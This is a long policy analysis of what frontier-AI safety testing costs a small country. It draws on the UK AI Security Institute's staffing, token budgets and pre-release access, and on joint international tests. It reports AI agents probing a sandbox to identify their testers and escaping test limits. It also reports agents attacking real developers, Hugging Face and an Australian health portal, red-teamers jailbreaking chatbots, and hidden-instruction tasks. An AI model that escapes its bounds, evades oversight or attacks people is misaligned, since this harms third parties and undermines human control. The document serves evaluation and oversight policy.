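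Spending per resident varies even more than the totals. The UK, with about 69 million people, spends just under £1 per resident a year on AISI. Canada spends about 24 Canadian cents, and the United States about 3 US cents. A country of 5 million would spend £4.8 million a year at the British rate, C$1.2 million at the Canadian rate, and $150,000 at the American rate, which is too little to pay one AISI researcher at the top of the salary scale. But population is a poor guide to what a country needs, because a model is no less dangerous in a small country than in a large one.

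### Pay and recruitment

AISI pays salaries of up to £145,000, which the New York Times article converts to about $195,000. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, and some call the job a "tour of duty". AISI's technical salaries consist of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". Another government could add a similar allowance if its ordinary pay scales were too low for AI engineers.

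It might still struggle to hire them. People who accept a large pay cut presumably want something else from the job, and AISI can offer them unreleased models, colleagues who have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a route to the prime minister. A new team of seven could offer little of this. Staff would also leave when their tours of duty ended, and each departure would affect a small team more.

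Security vetting further limits whom an institute can hire. The two lower levels of British vetting that AISI uses usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Some jobs need no vetting, so newcomers can still do useful work. But GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that slow and restrictive clearance can prevent foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified settings, and it also mentions frustration with rigid promotion rules. A country of 5 million would probably need to recruit a larger share of its specialists from abroad than Britain does, so similar residence rules would hurt it more.

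Recruits can also lose money by selling investments that create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. Few governments could compensate anyone for giving up gains on that scale. In a country with only a handful of AI experts, most may work for the companies the government wants to test or own shares in them.

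### Which costs grow with the number of models

Some costs are *fixed*, meaning that an institute has to pay them before it tests its first model and pays little more to test its tenth. The secure test environment is the clearest example. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent, OpenClaw, into a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of its research timeline. The July incident followed, and on 1 October AISI published an account of its security improvements and the work still to do. A seven-person team running the same kind of agents would face the same dangers, so it could not reduce its protection in proportion to its size.

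Specialists are a fixed cost too. A biologist who can judge a laboratory procedure cannot also design a corporate network for a model to attack, so testing for each new risk requires at least one new expert, and preferably two so they can check each other's work. Building the tasks also takes time. AISI and SpecterOps spent five months on the Zero Energy range, and the work would have taken as long if they had planned to test only one model on it.

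However, tasks become too easy as models improve. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so it can no longer be used to tell whether a later model is better at hacking than they are. An institute that wants to keep measuring progress has to keep building harder tasks, so the "fixed" cost of task building recurs every year.

Free software reduces some of these costs. AISI had already published its Inspect evaluation tools, and in June 2026 it released its *Engineering Playbook*, which makes parts of its research software public. Using this software could save another country months of programming, but that country would still need engineers to install it, keep it secure and notice when something goes wrong.

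Variable costs, which rise with each model tested, include computing, elicitation, and the hours people spend reading transcripts or trying to break the model's safeguards. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, using an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Better safeguards take longer to break, so the cost of testing them should rise as companies improve them.

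### Why cheap tests can miss dangerous abilities

Computing may be the fastest-growing variable cost. Testers normally limit how many tokens an agent can use, and AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* shows how much the result can depend on that limit. AISI researchers gave frontier models increasingly large token budgets on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare, and recorded how performance changed.

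On AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 5 million would have recorded these as failures. On public software-engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

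AISI also calculated each model's *80% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes 80% of the time. On the hacking suite, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A minister who heard the first figure might think the model could manage only a small part of a serious attack, but the second is not far short of the 20 hours a human expert would need for "The Last Ones".

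The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. Newer models generally make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit hides more of their ability. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

Repeating a test more times at a low token limit does not solve the problem. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens. Suppose another institute ran a capable model on it 100 times with a limit of 10 million tokens, and the model failed every time. The 95% interval for its success rate would run from 0% to just under 4%, but would apply only to an attacker who stopped at 10 million tokens. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts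 when AISI allowed it 100 million.

The general finding is better supported than the exact numbers. AISI and Irregular had reached a similar conclusion in March in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has also seen a model use up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software that earlier models could not. The 14-hour figure is less certain because AISI's hacking suite had very few tasks of that length in May.

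Extra computing does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. A country with little money could therefore get reliable results from some tests of medical advice, but it would have much more trouble testing hacking ability.

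### What a larger token budget costs

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Finding the limits of models' ability therefore becomes more expensive as they become capable of longer tasks. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

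AISI's analysis of how many tokens a task needs covered 78 hacking tasks, so ten attempts at each would total 780. For a rough estimate of the cost, suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens, though real prices vary a great deal between models.

| Token limit per attempt | Maximum tokens for 780 attempts | Maximum cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.95 billion | $19,500 |
| 50 million | 39 billion | $390,000 |

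The higher figure equals the maximum pay of two AISI researchers. It is an upper limit because an agent that solves a task early stops using tokens. Testers can spend less by giving every attempt a small budget first and extending it only for attempts that have not yet succeeded. AISI's free tool *optstop* also saves computing by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which would help poorer institutes more than any discount, but it had not yet solved that problem in July 2026.

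### What seven people could cover

If a country of 5 million employed as many technical staff per head as the UK, it would have about seven:

100 × 5 million ÷ 69 million ≈ 7.2

AISI's website gives seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that may not), autonomy, influence on people, and the resilience of society. A team of seven could assign one person to each, but would then have nobody for chemical and biological risks or for the test environment. Each person could follow the research and advise ministers, but couldn't realistically build the tasks, run them safely, read the transcripts and get a second opinion on the result. If one left, the country would lose its only specialist in that area.

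Specialising changes this a great deal. Seven people who each work 220 days a year have 1,540 working days between them. Suppose that the test environment takes two of them full-time, or 440 days. For each risk, suppose that building and renewing the tasks takes 330 days, equivalent to three people for the five months that Zero Energy took. Finally, suppose that testing one model for one risk takes four people two weeks, or 40 days. If the team covers *r* risks, the number of models it can test in a year is

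(1,540 − 440 − 330*r*) ÷ 40*r*

These are assumptions, not AISI's figures, but they show how quickly fixed work uses up a small team's time. The last column of the table assumes the team borrows most of its tasks and software, so that the environment takes 220 days and each risk takes 110.

| Risks covered | Models tested per year, building its own tasks | Models tested per year, borrowing most of them |
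|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | Not enough staff for the fixed work | 5 |

With one risk, the fixed work takes 770 days, half of the team's year. At an institute with 100 technical staff, it would take only 3.5% of the year. Adding a second risk cuts the number of models the team can test from 19 to 5, because it has to build another set of tasks and test every model twice. With three risks, the team would spend nearly all its time preparing and could not finish testing a single model.

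Borrowing tasks helps most when a team wants to cover several risks, but saving on the test environment is dangerous. The last column is based on the assumption that one person can keep the environment secure, even at night and during holidays. AISI's agents went beyond their limits for three days before its much larger staff noticed, so a team of seven might be wiser to borrow the tasks and keep both security engineers.

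The team could run out of money before it runs out of staff time. At the British rate of spending per head, it would have £4.8 million a year. Seven salaries at AISI's ceiling would take £1 million, leaving about $5 million at the New York Times's exchange rate. Testing hacking skills with the 50-million-token limit could cost up to $390,000 per model. At that price, the money would cover 12 models at most, even before the country paid for offices, pensions or contractors, while the staff would have time for 19. The 2.5-million-token limit would bring the computing bill for all 19 below $400,000, but the team would risk telling its government that a model with a 14-hour horizon had a 2-hour one.

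A country of 5 million does not have to keep to the British ratio. On the same assumptions, 20 people building their own tasks could test 24 models a year for three risks, while seven people could not finish testing one model. Salaries for the team of 20 would cost at most £2.9 million, though the computing bill would grow with the number of tests.

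## How evaluators get access to unreleased models

Even a team with the money and staff to test closed models needs developers to provide them before release. AISI gets them through voluntary agreements and has no legal power to demand them. In 2026 the US government twice restricted what American companies could share abroad, and AISI went without at least one important model. It had recovered much of its access by October, but evidently even a country with excellent testers may not get the newest American models.

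### What a tester may get to see

Evaluators' access ranges from an ordinary customer account to permission to read the developer's files. Each kind of access helps them rule out different explanations for what a model does.

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the released product | What a customer, or a criminal with an account, can get out of the model | Whether the model failed for lack of skill or because a filter stopped it |
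| A version with the safeguards switched off | What the model itself can do | How well the released product resists misuse |
| The model's written reasoning | What the model took the situation to be when it acted | Influences that never appeared in the reasoning |
| The developer's internal records | How the company trained the model and what happened in earlier tests | Events the company did not record or will not share |

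The July incident at AISI illustrates why it helps evaluators to see an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was probably "genuinely real". It still seems to have decided that the two developers it was targeting were part of the test. A tester with only a log of the agent's actions would have seen it attack two strangers, but couldn't have told whether it had mistaken who they were or didn't care about them.

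A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acts, though. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated copies of AISI's original test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers could discover this only because they could rerun the scenario and question the model, which takes more than brief access before release.

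Internal records matter most for problems that arise while a company is still building or testing a model. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. In July, for example, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. An outsider who receives a finished model a week before its launch is too late to prevent such an incident, and may never hear of it unless the company opens its records.

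The length of access also matters. AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the model's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. Four days is enough time for several such runs, especially in parallel, but not for building a new range, and it leaves the developer little time to fix whatever the testers find.

### What AISI and the companies get from each other

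Outsiders cannot easily tell which models AISI's agreements with the major developers cover. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the early access Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. In May a minister told the House of Commons that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a conversation to full testing.

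Even Parliament has had trouble finding out more. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September. A foreign government that plans to rely on AISI's results should ask which models AISI has tested and for which risks, since public statements don't make this clear.

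The companies get skilled testers at the British taxpayer's expense. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A company may also gain some prestige. On 15 April 2026, ministers told business leaders in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than others. This warning also confirmed Anthropic's own account of how powerful the model was.

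A company that lets AISI test its models is also well placed to shape future technical standards. AISI plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements on them.

AISI is still not indispensable. CAISI also has testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). American companies can therefore have their models tested by their own government, which they have more reason to please than the UK's.

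### Why there is no legal power to compel

The British government under Keir Starmer promised an AI bill that would have made the institute an "arm's length" body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. But when asked about statutory powers for the institute in a parliamentary question in July 2025, the minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the promised binding rules for the most powerful models had stalled.

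The Hugging Face attack revived the question of whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised it with Narayan in a letter on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan announced new measures in October, but the legal changes among them concerned the reporting of AI-related security breaches by companies that run critical infrastructure. They would not give AISI a right of access to models.

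A law requiring developers to give evaluators access would be of limited help. Parliament could require developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain, and European Union legislation already lets the EU's AI Office demand access. Such a law would put pressure on a reluctant company, but if the US government told the company not to hand the model over, it would face conflicting orders and would probably obey the government that could shut down its business at home. It might launch later in Britain, or not at all. A small country with a similar law would have even less bargaining power because its market is smaller.

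### April to August 2026

In April 2026 AISI was the only non-American body with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Its test of Mythos Preview attracted attention abroad. By the end of the month Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, as ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported.

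Meanwhile, the US government was becoming more involved in deciding who could use new models. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

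On 9 June Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected users. AISI had been able to examine both beforehand. On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive, a type of order that normally stops sensitive technology from leaving the country. The directive suspended access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Olang', 2026), a sardonic essay written in Nairobi. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It cut off every customer, including Americans, saying it had no other way to be sure of complying.

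The directive restricted access by nationality rather than employer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that an American, Xander Davies, leads AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards. Read literally, the directive would have allowed Davies to use the models but barred his British colleagues. In practice, the general shutdown made the distinction irrelevant.

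The government's stated concern was national security. According to Anthropic, officials believed that users could get around Fable 5's protections by asking it to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic called this a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said other models could already do the same things. SC Media reported that more than 100 security specialists asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that defenders needed such models to repair software before attackers exploited it. Some of their colleagues disagreed, including Davi Ottenheimer, who accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat.

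The US government eased the restrictions in stages. By 27 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). The government later lifted the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered US officials more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had Mythos 5 again by 25 July, because the runs that went wrong began that day.

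The Trump administration treated OpenAI similarly but more politely, asking it to limit its next release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the company had agreed to a limited rollout, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff was "not our preferred long term model". In August the government went further and began requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to get its approval for the lists of partners who received their most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but sources who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC disagreed.

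In July the Commons science committee warned that the American restrictions showed even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, as MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026) reported. That danger affected AISI's tests in September.

### September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to AISI. ITPro reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) says the company gave no reason and did not connect the decision with AISI's July findings about Mythos 5. Anthropic's launch announcement did say that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access to international partners.

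AISI was still getting models from OpenAI. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, De Zoete wrote that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He also wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes both points. Anthropic's position was partly reassuring, since it meant the company had not singled AISI out, but it also meant that three years of working together had not earned AISI an exception.

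On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, but it is unclear whether AISI had tested any of them.

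On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1. By 11 October, 40 days after that model's launch, there was no public sign that AISI had received it.

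Most accounts describe the American instruction as a request, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. If so, the order was in force by 1 September, more than three weeks before anybody reported it. This is possible, particularly given Anthropic's remark about working with the US government, but no official has publicly confirmed it. The Indian Express noted that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

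Narayan's announcement is also limited evidence of a full recovery, because the one model he named came from Google, while Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is much stronger evidence because it shows that OpenAI was again supplying a model before release. There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic. Butcher includes the company among those whose access the US government restored, but neither Anthropic nor AISI appears to have said that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. AISI's October study of an Anthropic model tested the older Mythos 5. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in December AISI published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models and said it planned to test other companies' models.

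### Why the US government wanted to go first

British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The US government had a better reason than protectionism to delay access. A model that can find unknown software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional group of users makes it more likely that somebody will misuse the model or leak what it can do. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

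Recent events made this worry reasonable. The OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal became public on 23 September, the day before Politico's report, according to CNA. AISI had also lost control of its agents in July. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026). An American official could fairly have asked whether AISI was ready for a stronger model. But no official is known to have given this as a reason, and it would not explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from every other organisation outside the United States.

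Theft is another concern. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. That is a reason to keep fewer copies of a model. It applies less to testers who use the model remotely on the developer's servers, because they hold no copy that could be stolen.

The policy also has drawbacks for the United States. The flaws AISI finds in American products affect American users too, so delaying AISI's access delays the fixes. The head start is also limited. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the American security review would cover only closed models. Open-weight models catch up within months, and anyone can download them without US approval.

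The longer the American review takes, the more a US-first rule harms foreign testers. If American agencies received a model 30 days before release and finished in ten, AISI would have 20 days, far longer than it had with GPT-6.2 Astra. If they took all 30, AISI would get the model at the same time as the public. The official who spoke to Politico said that reviewing models first had been US policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that claim only if American agencies had already reviewed the model or had allowed an exception.

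### Whether expertise secures access

AISI's supporters can argue that it regained access because of its expertise. Anthropic chose it in April, when no other foreign body had the model, and the US government reversed its policy within weeks of the news becoming public. De Zoete credited "trusted relationships" for AISI's ability to test models that represent jumps in capability, Mint reported. A company has little reason to give a secret model to people who cannot find its faults or keep it secure.

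The opposing view is that access depends on the US government, however good the testers are. The best evidence is from September, when AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 even though it had roughly the same staff and skills as in April. Similar organisations in the United States did get it. CAISI has a far smaller budget than AISI, and there is no sign that it ever lost access, so being American evidently mattered more than funding.

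The reversal does not prove that expertise secures access either. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, who himself credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles III. AISI's reputation presumably helped ministers lobby. But Britain is also a close intelligence ally of the United States and can offer American technology executives a meeting with its king, which few other countries can do.

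The two views are compatible up to a point. The US government can stop an American company from sharing a model, and when it chooses not to, expertise helps determine which foreigners the company lets in. AISI's success in April suggests that expertise matters, but it could also owe something to Britain's alliance with the United States or to the promises that Sunak obtained in 2023. The evidence for an American veto, which includes the events of September, is stronger because the US government used one openly in June. Narayan seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Asked how long the restored access would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

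### What this means for a country with no institute

If expertise were enough to gain access to unreleased models, a small country could do so by becoming very good at one kind of evaluation. For instance, a university team that was among the world's best at testing biological safeguards might persuade a developer to give it access, as AISI did on a larger scale. Building that expertise would take several years and a steady budget, but the country could expect some return on the investment.

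The events of 2026 make that a risky plan. The same team could do everything right and still lose its access because of a decision in Washington that its government had no say in. Britain had a minister who could lobby the White House and a prime minister who met Trump the week of Politico's report. A country without that influence might wait much longer for access, possibly without any press coverage.

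A government that relies on AISI's results still depends on AISI's access to models. If AISI does not get Mythos 5.1, its partners get no British assessment of it. They may also find out late, because the British government does not routinely announce which models AISI has. A partner government could ask AISI to notify it promptly and confidentially whenever AISI loses access to a major model. This would take little effort and would reveal nothing about the model's abilities.

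It would also be sensible to spend most of a small testing budget on work that can continue when pre-release access is interrupted. A team that tested only unreleased American models could have had nothing to test for much of September 2026. Open-weight models are the obvious choice, and a team can also test closed models through an ordinary account from the day of release. Pre-release access would then be a welcome addition.

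### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies offered a different kind of access in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside testers who work within a company. He committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not its competitors did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

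Embedded evaluators could see much more than AISI usually does. They could follow a model through training, read the records of internal tests, and learn about an incident such as the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. They could also check a company's statements about how it trained a model, which AISI normally has to take on trust. But the pledges, like AISI's agreements, are voluntary. The pledges' value will depend on who chooses the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and what they may tell outsiders.

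That last point matters most to foreign governments, because a report that goes only to the company's board doesn't help a health ministry in another country. If evaluators may publish a summary for each major model, every government would benefit equally, including those with no testers of their own. A government could also try to place one of its specialists in such a team, which would be far cheaper than building an institute.

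An evaluator's nationality could limit their work. The June directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so under the same wording a Kenyan or British evaluator would lose access to the model even in the company's own office. An American evaluator could keep access, but the US government might object to them briefing foreign officials before it had finished its own review.

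Governments without an institute might do better to ask for something narrower, such as a promise that embedded evaluators will warn any country whose systems a company's agents have entered. The intrusion into the Australian health portal happened in June, and the public learned of it in late September. Such a warning would reveal very little about an unreleased model, so the US government would have less reason to block it.

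## How the international network runs joint tests

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes design a test together and run it on the same models. None of the exercises appears to have used an unreleased model, and most of the models were open-weight. A country outside the Network could therefore have done much of the same work. Getting invited would have been harder, because the Network does not appear to have published rules for joining.

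### Who belongs and how a country joins

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments agreed to create it in Seoul in May 2024 and launched it in San Francisco on 21 November. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU. In September, the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

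*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible to join. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) did not add a procedure, but it made membership easier by allowing a country to send a "government mandated office" instead of an institute. The announcement of the San Francisco meeting called the ten members "initial", which suggests that the organisers expected more, but AISI still listed the same ten in July 2026. A government that wants to join would have to ask an existing member, and it could not know in advance what would qualify it.

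AISI is the obvious member to ask because the UK coordinates the Network. The members gave the UK that role in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, where they also dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Earlier that year, the Network had no settled chair between the Paris summit in February and July, according to slides by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute.

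The US government also wants American participation in the Network to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A country on poor terms with Washington might therefore struggle to join, however good its testers are.

No government outside the ten members appears among the participants in the second or third exercise, but other organisations have taken part. Australia, which had announced little about an institute of its own in 2024, drew on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Companies and civil society groups have also attended the Network's meetings. A university in a non-member country might also get involved,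 as a partner of a member government.

### The pilot of November 2024

The first exercise was a trial run for the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The Korean institute's slides list three public tests: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (exam questions in many languages).

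None of these measures a dangerous ability. The institutes wanted to find out whether they could test the same model, using software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and compare their results. According to the Korean slides, the pilot showed that testing in several languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to agree on their methods first.

### Ten languages

The second exercise tested whether models' protections hold in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it and published a first account in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

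The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages. The other institutes checked translations and judged the answers in languages their staff could speak (Canada handled Cantonese, for instance). Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a slightly different computing set-up changed the results.

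Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The report names the models but does not match them to the scores. Answers were generally a little worse in other languages than in English. Mandarin and Japanese lagged, as did languages with less training data. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Jailbreaking prompts were the most likely to produce unacceptable answers. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them.

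A third AI model graded the same answers, so the institutes could compare its grades with those of the human reviewers. It disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. A country that relied only on an AI grader to test models in its own language could miss these cases.

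The exercise had several faults. The institutes based their results on one run per language, few people reviewed each language, and many translations were too literal. The Canadian team found a subtler problem when it judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. A correctly translated prompt can still be a bad test in another country, and a local lawyer may notice this sooner than an AI engineer.

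### Agents, fraud and private information

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents in two halves, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both.

Singapore's institute led the first half. Its staff gave two models simulated tools, such as email and web search, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page with a malicious instruction hidden in it. The rest were harmless but vague, so that a careless agent could, for example, send private data to the wrong one of two people with the same name. The national teams then read the records of each run and marked the run as a pass or fail.

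The stronger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one 23%. In the multilingual exercise, models had responded safely to up to 99% of the prompts in a category. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop means little, but the drop is fair evidence that a model can refuse to describe a crime and still help commit it when it has tools.

An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the tools, so a fail did not always mean danger. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Incompetence could also make a model look safer. The weaker model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on sensitive information, and the Canadian team suspected that it could not follow the hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they learned the language better.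 A government that sees a reassuring score in its own language should check whether the model could do the task.

AI graders did worse here than in the multilingual exercise. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The graders were usually too lenient, but in the Japanese team's analysis of the English tasks with hidden instructions, the AI grader passed one model only 26% of the time, compared with 66% for people.

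Some agents also identified their environment as a simulation. One filled in an application with a false identity while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". AISI had the same difficulty a year later with GPT-6 Astra.

France and South Korea used the exercise for side experiments. France rewrote the instructions for the AI grader and tried them on a model it hosted itself. South Korea tested models of different sizes and found that the larger ones were generally safer, with one exception on fraud that it could not explain. Both experiments needed some computing power but no agreement with a developer.

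The report does not name the models in this exercise, but it says the stronger agent had closed weights and the weaker one open weights. The same was true of the two graders. The closed models were probably already on sale, in which case a newcomer could have paid to use them through an ordinary account.

### Agents and hacking

AISI led the other half of the exercise. It ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia, while Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The models, E and F, were both openly released. They made ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges from a public collection called Cybench and 79 from another, Intercode. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

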